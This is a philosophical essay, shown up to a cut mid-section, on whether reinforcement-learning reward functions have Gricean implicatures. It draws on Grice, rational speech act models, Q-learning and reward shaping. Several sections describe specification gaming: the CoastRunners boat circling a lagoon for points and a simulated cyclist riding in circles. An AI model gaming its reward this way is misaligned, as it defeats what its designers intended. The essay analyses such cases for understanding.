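# Whether Numeric Reward Functions Are Utterances with Implicatures

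## Reward functions and Grice's account of implied meaning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function assigns a number to how well it did, and the training procedure makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward function usually captures only roughly what its designer wants, so a system can score well in ways the designer never wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming.

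Some writers describe these cases in terms of conversation, saying that the designer implied more than the reward function specified. The system did only what the function specified and missed the implication, they say, as an overly literal listener would. The philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) gave the standard account of how people imply things, and "implicature" is his word for what they imply. His account sets conditions for implicature, so one can ask whether a reward function meets them.

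### A number at every step

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, build it from five parts: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, a reward function r that maps every state to a number, and a horizon H, the number of steps the system plans over. For a boat in a racing game, a state might record the boat's position and which targets are standing, and an action might be a turn to the left. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action at each state and time step. The best policy maximises the expected sum of rewards,

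E[ r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(s_H) ],

where the expectation averages over everything chance might do, weighted by its probability.

Only that sum determines which policy is best. The intended objective (what the designer wants the system to achieve) affects this only to the extent that the rewards reflect it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the formalism does not specify where r came from. This is a large gap here because Grice's account is mostly about who produced an utterance, for whom and for what purpose.

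OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the standard illustration, an agent their team trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The agent ended up circling in an isolated lagoon, where it repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing its laps to their reappearance. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way on the track, yet it scored more than a normal run of the course can yield. Clark and Amodei report that its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

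Suppose each target is worth 10 points, a clean run of the course hits 40 targets, and one lap of the lagoon hits 3. If an episode has time for 16 laps, the lagoon yields 480 points and the course 400. Neither total includes points for crossing the finishing line, so maximising the total gives no incentive to cross it.

In the original account, the points were the game's own score. The OpenAI team used that score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect "the informal goal of finishing the race". DeepMind (2020) instead describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward given on the way to a goal, which suggests that somebody added them to encourage racing. In the original account, the people who wanted the race finished did not write the scoring rule, which will matter for identifying a speaker.

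Clark and Amodei offer two diagnoses without distinguishing them. They attribute the case to a misspecified reward function, which is the designer's error. But they also hope for goals that "can't be misinterpreted by our AI agents", and misinterpreting a goal would be an error by the agent. The comparison with implicature depends on this second diagnosis.

### Saying and implicating

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, introduces the distinction between saying and implicating with an example. A asks B how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank. B replies that he is getting on quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. In the remark about prison, B said only that the friend has not been there, but may have meant that he is the sort of person who yields to temptation. Grice keeps "say" close to the conventional meaning of the words and uses "implicate"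 for the rest of what B meant.

Some implicatures, called conventional, depend on the meaning of a particular word. Someone who calls a man English and "therefore" brave indicates that his bravery follows from his being English, although in Grice's strict sense of "say," the speaker has not said this. The argument about rewards concerns only conversational implicatures, which depend on general features of talk.

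The main such feature is the cooperative principle. Grice observes that participants in a conversation normally recognise some common purpose, or at least an accepted direction, and expect each other to contribute what it requires at each stage. He sorts the more specific expectations, which he calls maxims, into four categories. The maxims of Quantity call for as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Those of Quality call for speakers to avoid saying what they believe is false or lack evidence for. Relation has a single maxim, to be relevant. The maxims of Manner call for speaking clearly, briefly, in good order and without ambiguity.

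Grice's maxims are not limited to speech, and he gives a practical counterpart for each category. A person mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt. Someone mixing a cake does not expect to be handed a good book, and a partner in any task should make clear what he is contributing and do it promptly. Grice also concedes that he framed the maxims too narrowly, around the exchange of information, and that the scheme should extend to "influencing or directing the actions of others". Anyone who wants to apply his account to rewards will rely on that remark, because rewards are meant to direct action.

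Grice's definition of implicature may exclude reward functions, though. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* explains, Grice reserved the term for meaning something by saying that something is the case. People also convey things by asking questions and giving commands, which falls outside the term even though it resembles implicature in many important ways. A reward looks more like a command than a report, so on the strictest reading it would have no implicatures. That would settle little beyond terminology. The substantive question is whether the same kind of reasoning, from what someone produced to what they must have meant, applies to rewards.

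Grice states the conditions for that reasoning as follows, with names that the Stanford entry supplies. A speaker who says p conversationally implicates q provided that:

1. the hearer is to presume that the speaker is observing the maxims, or at least the cooperative principle (the cooperative presumption);
2. the supposition that the speaker thinks q is required to square what he said with that presumption (determinacy);
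3. the speaker thinks, and would expect the hearer to think that he thinks, that the hearer can work out or intuitively grasp that the supposition is required (mutual knowledge).

In the banker example, B's remark about prison seems irrelevant, but A has no reason to think that B has stopped cooperating. The remark is relevant if B thinks the friend is potentially dishonest, and B knows that A can see this. B has therefore implicated that the friend is potentially dishonest.

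Two features of conversational implicatures serve as tests. The first is calculability. A hearer may grasp an implicature intuitively, but she must be able to replace the intuition with an argument. Grice says this argument draws on the conventional meaning of the words, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context, and background knowledge. It also draws on the fact that both parties have all of these and know or assume that they do, which makes the context shared.

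The second test is cancellability. Since a speaker can always opt out of cooperating, he can withdraw an implicature without contradicting himself, as in "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do". The context can also cancel it. The supposed implicature of the boat's reward passes this test, because the OpenAI team could have attached a note to the score saying that only points mattered without contradicting the scoring rule. But a plain omission passes too. If someone forgets to put milk on a shopping list, adding "and no milk" would not contradict the list, so the test cannot distinguish what is implied from what is left out.

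Philosophers dispute whether ordinary speech meets Grice's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several difficulties. People use irony and understatement in private journals, outside any conversation. A defendant under hostile questioning can implicate that he was not at the bank by answering that he took his mother to hospital that day. Determinacy often fails because a speaker who said something odd could usually have been cooperating in several ways. Grice's reasoning also yields implicatures that speakers rarely mean. The steps that lead from "some athletes smoke" to "not all do" lead equally well to "it is not the case that several do". Failing one of the conditions therefore does not prove that a reward carries no implied meaning, but anyone who calls the boat's behaviour a missed implicature then needs another account of how the implicature arises.

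### "Some of the apples are red"

The inference from "some" to "not all" is the textbook case of implicature. Linguists call it a scalar implicature because "some" and "all" sit on a scale of strength. The name is unrelated to the scalar rewards of reinforcement learning, where "scalar" just means a single number. The two are easy to confuse because number words do produce scalar implicatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Optimality-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to Implicature* discusses how people normally take "three children came to the party" to mean exactly three. A reward of 3 is not a number word in a sentence, so it doesn't produce this inference.

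The rational speech acts model turns the textbook case into arithmetic. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, call its basic version a direct formalisation of Grice's idea. It has three layers, each of which reasons about the one below:

- literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × [1 if u is true in s, otherwise 0]
- speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp( α × ( log L₀(s | u) − C(u) ) )
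- pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

Here s is a state of the world, u is an utterance, P(s) is the prior probability of the state, and C(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as its length. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one calculates the right-hand side for each option and rescales the results to sum to 1. The parameter α is the speaker's rationality. The higher it is, the more reliably she picks the most useful utterance.

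Suppose two worlds are equally likely before the speaker says anything. Some but not all of the apples are red in one, and all are red in the other. The speaker can say "some" or "all", with no penalty for either, and α is 1.

The literal listener hears "some". The sentence is true in both worlds, because "some" does not literally exclude "all", so he keeps his priors and gives each world probability 1/2. If he had heard "all", he would have given the all-red world probability 1.

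When α is 1 and utterances have no cost, the exponential undoes the logarithm, so the speaker scores each utterance by the probability that the literal listener would give to the true world on hearing it. In the not-all world, "all" is false and scores 0, so she says "some" with probability 1. In the all-red world, "some" scores 1/2 and "all" scores 1, which rescale to probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

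When the pragmatic listener hears "some", it multiplies each world's prior probability by the probability that the speaker would choose "some" in that world. This gives 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for the not-all world and 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 for the all-red world. Dividing each by their sum, 2/3, gives probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4.

| On "some" | Not all red | All red |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief | 1/2 | 1/2 |
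| Speaker's chance of choosing "some" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The rise in the listener's belief in "not all" from 1/2 to 3/4 is the implicature. It arises because the speaker could have said "all" but did not. If "all" were unavailable, she would have to say "some" in both worlds, and the pragmatic listener's belief would return to 1/2. Raising α to 4 lowers the chance of "some" in the all-red world to 1/17, which raises the listener's belief in "not all" to 17/18. The result also depends on how the worlds are divided. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) uses four cookies and five equally likely worlds, one for each number of cookies Alex could have eaten. When Alex ate all four, the speaker has a 0.2 chance of saying "some", so by the same rule a listener who hears "some" gives that world a probability of 1/16.

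A listener's prior beliefs can outweigh the inference from "some" to "not all". Suppose the pragmatic listener starts out 90% sure that all the apples are red, while the speaker still assumes a literal listener with no such leaning. When the pragmatic listener hears "some", his belief in "not all" rises from 10% to 25%. He has drawn the inference but still thinks the apples are probably all red. Scontras and colleagues point out this possibility in general terms.

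What a listener can infer also depends on what the speaker knows. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) extended the model to speakers who may have seen only part of the scene, and in two experiments its predictions fitted people's judgments well. Stanford SOIL's *Modeling pragmatic inference* illustrates this with three apples. If the listener knows that the speaker has looked at only two of them, "some" is weaker evidence for "not all", because the speaker was in no position to claim "all". A reward designer who has not explored every part of a game is in a similar position. If nobody on the CoastRunners team had noticed the lagoon, the lack of a penalty for circling in it is weak evidence of the team's attitude to that behavior.

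Grice's maxims appear in the part of the model that describes the speaker. Scontras and colleagues show that, with flat priors, her choice probabilities break down into factors for truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Quality, Quantity and Manner. The model also represents cooperation by assuming that she wants the listener to reach the right belief. Related game-theoretic accounts express the same assumption through a single utility function that sender and receiver share.

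Whoever builds the model stipulates a listener, a literal meaning for each utterance, a list of alternatives and a speaker who wants the listener to interpret the utterance correctly. The calculations follow from these assumptions, so the model cannot be used to check them. People have written down the same equations for reward functions, but that alone does not show that a reward function has a literal meaning or a listener.

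### What the two sides disagree about

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the comparison explicitly, calling the speaker in models of pragmatic language "directly analogous to the reward designer". Their method, inverse reward design, uses the reward a designer wrote and the environment she wrote it for to infer what she wanted. They cite the boat among the failures they hope to prevent.

In Grice's terms, the claim would be that the boat missed an implicature. By using the score as the reward, the designers "said" that hitting targets is good. Someone who presumed that they were cooperating, and knew that CoastRunners is a racing game, would have to suppose that they wanted the race finished. The designers could expect a competent audience to see that, so they implicated it.

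How plausible this claim is depends on which of Grice's examples we compare it to. In one, a professor writes a reference for a candidate for a philosophy job and mentions only his command of English and his regular attendance. The professor knows that the reader wants more and deliberately withholds it, intending the reader to notice. The CoastRunners team, by contrast, believed that the score reflected the goal, so they saw nothing missing for an audience to fill in. The claim fits better with Grice's example of a driver who says he is out of petrol and a passer-by who tells him there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by implicates that the garage is, or at least may be, open, though he breaks no maxim and may not think about the opening hours separately. If the boat's designers implicated anything, they did so in this unreflective way. But the third condition still requires the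 passer-by to think that the driver can work out what he is implying, and it is doubtful that the OpenAI team thought anything like this about a learning algorithm.

Critics of the comparison argue that reward functions do not meet the conditions Grice's account sets for implied meaning. They say a number comes without the context that lets a driver understand a remark about a garage. They also argue that training is not a joint enterprise with an accepted purpose, so there is no cooperation to presume, and that nothing receiving the reward is an audience that could recognise what the designer meant. Defenders reply mainly to the point about context, arguing that the training environment, the designer's choices, the norms of the field and any instructions that come with the reward can supply the context that the number lacks.

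Whether the reward carried an implicature matters partly because it affects where the fault lies. If it did, the boat circled because the reward was misunderstood, and better interpretation is a natural remedy. If it did not, the designers chose a rule that ranked circling above racing, and the training procedure did what it was built to do. Interpretation could still guard against the designers' mistakes in that case, but it would not be correcting a misunderstanding.

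Looking for implied meaning can also do harm. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) combines the pragmatic listener with inference about rewards, but its speaker uses ordinary utterances, both instructions and descriptions, from which the listener learns what is rewarding. The pragmatic listener did best when it knew the speaker's horizon, roughly how far ahead she was looking when choosing her words. When it assumed a longer horizon than hers, it overgeneralised and did worse than the literal listener. Inferring the horizon along with the rewards made the listener more cautious and avoided that risk. Looking for implied meaning therefore helps only if the listener has a roughly accurate model of the speaker, and the same would be true of a system that looked for implied wishes behind a reward.

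### Three candidates for the utterance

"The reward" can mean three different things, and arguments on both sides tend to slide from one to another.

It can mean the code, such as the text of the CoastRunners rule that gives points for hitting targets. Code is the most sentence-like of the three because it has an author and an exact content. But the makers of a video game wrote this rule for human players. If the rule implied anything about finishing the race, it did so to those players, years before the OpenAI team reused it for a learning agent.

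It can mean the reward signal, the stream of numbers that the training procedure uses at each step. In the lagoon, that was a run of points, each awarded automatically when a target went down. No one chose any of these numbers at the time. To work out an implicature on Grice's account, a hearer starts from "he has said that p" and asks why he said it, but for a single reward in a case like this there is no "he" to ask about. A human trainer who hands out rewards one at a time is different, because she chooses each one and may well do so with a learner in view.

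Finally, it can mean the designer's act of choosing to train on this game with this score as the reward. The designer has a purpose and had alternatives, such as a bonus for crossing the line. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues need this reading because their speaker is the designer, who picks a proxy reward, the function actually written down, from a set of possible ones. Choosing is not talking, but that does not count against this reading. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) treats the design of artefacts as communication and studies it with a game in which some people act as designers and others, as players, have to infer how the artefact works. Those players, however, are people who can ask themselves why someone made the artefact that way. In the boat's case, the designer made the choice before training began, and the training procedure received the numbers but no record of the choice.

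## Whether giving a reward means anything, and what it says literally

People implicate one thing by saying another. So a reward can carry an implicature only if whoever gives it means something by it, as speakers mean things by their words, and only if it has a literal content that the implicature goes beyond.

A speaker can mean something other than what she says without implicating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature* gives the example of the baseball player Yogi Berra, who once said that Texas has a lot of "electrical votes". He meant electoral votes, but we would not say he implicated this, because he used the wrong word by accident. Likewise, a designer who types the wrong number into a reward function does not implicate the number she meant.

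### Spots, smoke and bus bells

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two senses of "mean". In the natural sense, one state of affairs indicates another because the two are causally connected, as in "Those spots mean measles" or "smoke means fire", the example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*. "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full" uses the non-natural sense.

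Two of Grice's tests are useful here. The first is whether we can say that a sign means something and then add that it isn't so. We can't say that a patient's spots mean measles and add that he doesn't have measles, but we can say that the bell on a bus means the bus is full and add that it isn't, because the conductor has made a mistake. The second test is whether we can conclude that somebody meant something by the sign, or at least should have, which we can for the bell but not for the spots.

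Sentences about rewards divide in the same way. "This reward means that the boat will circle" expresses natural meaning, because it predicts an effect from a cause. "This reward means that the boat is to finish the race" must express non-natural meaning, because it attributes a demand to somebody. Only non-natural meaning could support an implicature.

For convenience, Grice also counts "she meant to do something" as a natural use of "meant". The OpenAI team meant to produce a boat that finished races, and they used the score for that purpose. But anyone who acts deliberately has a purpose, so it doesn't follow that they meant, by using the score, that the boat should finish. A complaint that a system ignored what its designer meant may therefore be right about her purpose but wrong about what she communicated.

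### From the handkerchief to the drawing

Grice first rejects a causal account of meaning, which he takes roughly from C. L. Stevenson. On that account, a sign means whatever attitude it tends to produce in an audience as a result of long conditioning. Grice objects that people who see a man put on a tail coat tend to conclude that he is going to a dance, but putting on the coat does not mean that he is, even if onlookers had to learn the connection. The objection also applies to rewards, because training by reward is a kind of conditioning. A learner's reliable response to a reward therefore does not show that the reward means anything.

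Grice then builds up his account one intention at a time, because neither intending to produce a belief nor also wanting the audience to recognise that intention is enough for non-natural meaning. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near a murder scene so that the detective will suspect its owner intends to produce a belief, but he doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead, and presumably wants her to recognise that intention. Grice still denies that Herod means anything by it in the non-natural sense, because openly letting someone know something is different from telling them.

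Someone means something by x, in the non-natural sense, if he intends x to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. For example, someone might show Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X, or draw a picture of the same scene and show him that. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he had come across it by accident. The drawing would do so only if he thought the person was trying to inform him and wasn't just doodling, so only the drawing has non-natural meaning.

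The effect can be an action as well as a belief, so the definition covers orders and requests. Grice gives parallel pairs for these.

| Effect wanted | Works without recognition | Works through recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Mr X suspects an affair | Showing him a photograph | Showing him a drawing |
| A greedy visitor leaves the room | Throwing a pound note out of the window | Pointing to the door |
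| A car stops | A policeman stands in its way | A policeman waves |

Grice adds that giving the visitor "a little push" might also mean something, despite the physical contact, if it gets him to leave by showing him what his host wants.

### The code, the numbers and the choice

The three candidates for the utterance give different results on this test. The makers of CoastRunners may have meant human players to learn something from the scoring code, but they had no such intention towards OpenAI's agent. A designer who writes a reward function for her own learner intends it to affect that learner, but she usually doesn't expect the learner to recognise why she wrote it.

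Nobody chooses the numbers in the reward stream one by one, but as traffic lights show, this need not stop them from meaning something. Grice accepts that a change to red means that the traffic is to stop, though he finds it very unnatural to say that somebody meant this by the change. He thinks the meaning still involves some reference to somebody's intentions. Drivers stop at the light because they understand what it is for, whereas a barrier across the road would stop them even if they didn't. The points in the lagoon worked like the barrier, because they could affect the learner without its understanding what they were for. A human trainer who gives each reward herself might want the learner to take a hint from it, and she would then be more like the conductor ringing his bell.

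The designer's decision to train on this game with this score is the best candidate, because it is a deliberate act with an intended effect. But it resembles throwing the pound note out of the window. The host expects the visitor's greed to get him out of the room, whether or not the visitor guesses why the host threw the money. The OpenAI team likewise expected the training procedure to raise the score, and their plan did not depend on the agent recognising anything.

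### A reward as a lever

This is the main objection to treating rewards as utterances: a reward acts on a learner as a lever acts on a load, and it has its effect whether or not anyone recognises an intention behind it. The arithmetic of Q-learning, a standard training method, shows this directly. The method keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step, it updates the estimate:

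Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is the highest estimate for any action a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far each step moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the estimate for turning left is 5, the turn earns 10 points, and the best estimate in the next state is 10. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × (10 + 9 − 5) = 6.4. Like the photograph, the 10-point reward has the same effect whether the designer chose it after a month's thought or typed it by mistake. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) observe in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that the theory and algorithms of reinforcement learning are completely insensitive to the source of rewards.

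Another of Grice's cases strengthens the objection. He imagines a person who blushes whenever he hears a special grunt and recognises that the speaker wants him to blush. Grice still denies that the grunt means anything, because recognising the speaker's wish must give the audience a reason to respond, and the response must be within the audience's control. In the update rule, the reward causes the new estimate but is not a reason for it.

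The lever objection doesn't strip the meaning from the rewards people give each other, as Grice's remarks on pay show. If his college stopped his salary altogether, he would accuse it of ruining him, but if it cut the salary by half a crown, a trivial sum, he might accuse it of insulting him. Losing the whole salary would harm him whether or not he saw an intention behind it, but the small cut hurts only because he sees one. Small changes in Q-learning have no effect of this kind. Cutting the reward above from 10 to 9 only lowers the new estimate from 6.4 to 6.3.

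One answer to the objection is to build a learner for which recognition matters. A robot using inverse reward design acts on what it infers the designer wanted. But in the formal model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the designer chooses her reward for an agent that will simply try to earn it. She doesn't intend the robot to recognise her purpose, so the robot infers it as a detective would from footprints. A designer who knew how the robot worked and wrote her reward for it to interpret would come much closer to meaning something by that reward.

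### Gestures, questions and orders

Another reply is that speaker meaning doesn't require language. Grice uses "utterance" as a neutral word for anything that might have non-natural meaning, and his examples include bells, waves and drawings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, in which someone answers "How are you feeling?" by taking a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag. She means that she isn't well, though no convention gives the bottle that meaning.

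Bennett (1991), in *How do Gestures Succeed?*, argues more generally that someone can mean something in an isolated case without relying on rules or conventions. He describes two ways of getting someone to close a window. In one, he convincingly pretends to be suffering from a draught. In the other, he shivers with obvious exaggeration and makes a show of looking at the window. The exaggerated shivers are no evidence that he is cold. For them to show that he wants the window closed, the other person must see that he is performing for that purpose. Bennett calls this intention-dependent evidence.

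Dynel (2011), in *Turning speaker meaning on its head*, argues that gestures and other non-verbal signals can generate conversational implicatures as well as something like "what is said". If that is right, the fact that a reward is a number and not a sentence does not rule out an implicature.

It also doesn't matter much that a reward asserts nothing. Braun's *Implicating Questions* modifies Grice's theory so that people can implicate propositions by asking questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with a man who is asked how he feels and replies "How do I look?", meaning that he feels terrible. It adds that Braun also counts what people convey indirectly by giving orders as implicature. Someone who tells a friend to take an umbrella can implicate that it's going to rain. So a reward that worked as an order could have implicatures in this wider sense.

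These replies answer the objection that rewards are not sentences or assertions, but they do not answer the lever objection. The exaggerated shivers, the aspirin bottle and the question about looks all work because somebody recognises what the other person intends. In ordinary training, the reward works without any such recognition.

### Three things a reward could say

Even if a designer means something by a reward, we still need to know the reward's literal meaning to find an implicature. Bennett divides utterances into statements, which are meant to produce belief, and injunctions, which are meant to produce action. He also mentions the old idea that truth conditions fix the meaning of a statement and obedience conditions fix the meaning of a command. A proposed reading of a reward should therefore specify what would make it true or what would count as obeying it.

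On the value reading, a reward of 10 for a state is a statement that the state is worth 10 to the designer, which is true if she values it that much compared with other states. On the instruction reading, the reward function is an order to earn the highest total reward possible, and the learner obeys by following an optimal policy. On the training-behaviour reading, which comes from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the reward is a claim about how to behave in the situations the designer had in mind. They call the proxy reward "merely a statement about what behavior is good in the training environment".

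We can compare these readings using pairs of reward functions that a designer could swap without changing her mind about anything. If two such functions contradict each other under a reading, that reading is probably wrong about what they literally mean.

### Changing the numbers without changing the best behaviour

Shaping, which uses extra rewards to guide a learner towards a goal, can go wrong in the same way as the CoastRunners points. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

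Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping in 1999 that avoids this. As Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains, they assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When action a takes the learner from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The action a doesn't appear on the right, so the extra reward depends only on where the learner was and where it ended up. Ng and colleagues proved that, under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with these extra rewards is also optimal without them. Klassen also states the converse.

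To see why, add up the extra rewards over n steps, discounting each in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate terms cancel, and the sum reduces to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as n grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so the learner's actions can't change it.

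Klassen illustrates the theorem with a bicycle that has to pass through four positions in a row to reach a goal. There is no discounting (γ = 1). Each move between neighbouring positions, in either direction, has a reward of −1, and the last move into the goal has a reward of 100. The direct route has three ordinary moves, so its total reward is −3 + 100 = 97. Going back one position and forward again lowers the total by 2.

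A designer who wants faster learning might add a flat bonus of 3 for each ordinary move forward. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so each detour back and forward again adds 1 to the total. The bicycle gets the highest total by going back and forth for as long as it can. If the designer instead gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9, an ordinary move forward gives −1 + 3 = 2 and a move back gives −1 − 3 = −4. A detour then lowers the total by 2, as it did before the bonus.

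| Behaviour | Original reward | Flat bonus | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One detour on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten detours on the way | 77 | 116 | 86 |

Every total in the last column is 9 higher than in the original, because 9 is the difference in potential between the goal and the starting position. The order of the totals and the gaps between them are the same. If the CoastRunners points had taken this form, the boat would have gained no net benefit from them by circling the lagoon and returning to the same place with the same targets standing.

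Shaping counts heavily against the value reading. On that reading, the original function means that moving forward is slightly bad and the shaped one means that it is good, although the designer wants the same thing in both cases. She can also choose any potentials she likes. If the second position has a potential of −1,000, the move into it earns −1,001, the move out of it earns 1,005, and the direct route still totals 106. Nobody could learn from those numbers how much she cares about the second position.

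The instruction reading easily accounts for this. The original and shaped functions are different orders that a learner obeys in the same way, much as someone would obey "leave by the north door" and "leave by the red door" by using the same door if the north door is red.

The training-behaviour reading also passes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expects an agent whose probability of taking a route is proportional to the exponential of the route's total reward. Adding 9 to every total multiplies each exponential by e⁹, and this factor cancels when the exponentials are rescaled to sum to 1. The agent takes each route with the same probability as before, so the claim about good behaviour stays the same, whereas the flat bonus would have changed it.

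Wiewiora proves a result that also bears on the lever objection. One Q-learner receives the shaping rewards, and another doesn't but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s) in each state. Given the same experiences, both make the same updates, and under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions they are equally likely to take each action next. A designer can therefore replace the shaping rewards with a change to the learner's initial estimates and get the same behaviour. If the rewards were a message to the learner, the designer could deliver it just as well by adjusting the learner directly.

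Other changes, such as doubling every reward, also leave the best behaviour the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

### Rewards that differ from the goal on purpose

Shaping of this kind keeps the best policy fixed, but a designer can have good reason to use a reward that changes it. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues) describes an optimal reward problem, in which a designer judges an agent's behaviour by one reward function and must choose a second to build into the agent to guide it. The two can differ because the agent is limited. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) states that a designer can benefit from giving such an agent goals that differ from her own.

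Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular agent the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. Fitness is whatever measure the designer uses to judge the agent's whole history. In their first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step it isn't hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty.

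They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This did better than any function that rewarded the agent only according to hunger. Every function that beat the best hunger-only function penalised the agent for being thirsty while it was hungry, and the ideal penalty was small, at 0.04. Some functions rewarded relief from thirst so much that the agent kept its thirst down but didn't eat often enough.

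In a second experiment the food was in boxes, and in one version no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps. The best reward function for that version encouraged the agent to open boxes from the start, long before this could improve its fitness, so the agent had already learned how to get the food when it appeared.

On the value reading, the table above would mean that thirst is bad for a hungry agent and good for a fed one, but thirst doesn't affect the fitness measure in either case. A weaker reading is that a reward function gives only the designer's ranking of whole courses of behaviour. This fits the bicycle example, where shaping left the ranking unchanged, but it fails here because two lifetimes with equal fitness can earn different total rewards if the agent was thirsty for longer in one of them.

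The reward can still be read as an instruction, but we can no longer infer from it what the designer wants. A coach may tell a beginner to aim above the target because the beginner's shots always drop. The instruction is clear, but the coach would not want a better player to follow it. Similarly, Singh and colleagues selected a reward for what a particular learner achieved with it during its lifetime, so earning the highest possible total reward would not necessarily bring the highest fitness. The learner would also have done worse if it had pursued the presumed goal directly, by replacing its reward with one based only on fitness.

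The training-behaviour reading must be amended to claim that a reward leads this learner to good behaviour, whatever a perfect learner would do with it. The definition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give allows this because it includes a model of the agent, but their method assumes that the designer expects a nearly optimal agent. They also note that in the optimal reward literature the proxy differs from the objective because the agent is limited, whereas in their own work it differs because designers make mistakes. The numbers alone don't show which has happened. A penalty for thirst could be a deliberate aid to a slow learner, a mistake, or a sign that the designer cares about thirst itself.

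### An instruction and a piece of evidence

The value reading therefore holds only in special cases, such as when a designer writes down exactly what she cares about for a learner that can pursue it. The other two readings remain possible, but one is a better starting point for an implicature than the other.

The training-behaviour reading is more useful for working out what a designer wants, but it describes something we infer from her choice of reward, not something she says. Her choice means that she expected the reward to work in training, in the same sense that spots mean measles. We can't say that her choice means this and then add that she didn't expect it, though we can add that her expectation was wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the written reward an observation and compare it to a demonstration, from which a robot can also learn what someone wants. This kind of inference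 doesn't require speaker meaning, so it doesn't require implicature either.

That leaves the instruction to earn as much as possible, which isn't in the code either, because another procedure could minimise the same function as a cost. The instruction comes from the designer's decision to use the function as a reward in training, so of the three candidates, only her choice could express it.

An implicature would then have to add "and finish the race" to "score as many points as you can". Another obstacle is that Grice counts only a speaker's primary intention towards what the speaker means. If he tells a man something in the hope that the man will act on it, the hoped-for action is not part of the meaning. The OpenAI team wanted a high score and assumed that racing would come with it. On that description, they expected that following the instruction would lead to finishing the race, but they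 did not mean this by the instruction.

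## Who the audience of a reward could be

On Grice's definition, a designer can mean something by a reward only if she means it for an audience. She could have four audiences in mind: the training algorithm, the policy it is training, a language model that can read the task or the scoring code, and the colleagues who read her code.

### Where the number goes

Policy-gradient methods are a large family of training algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without the table of estimates that Q-learning keeps. The policy is usually a neural network with adjustable weights θ, and π(a | s) is the probability it gives to action a in state s. When the network has acted and a reward R has come back, the simplest algorithm of this kind changes the weights by

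Δθ ∝ R · ∇ log π(a | s).

Moving the weights along the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) raises the log probability of the chosen action fastest. R determines how far they move, and a negative R moves them the opposite way.

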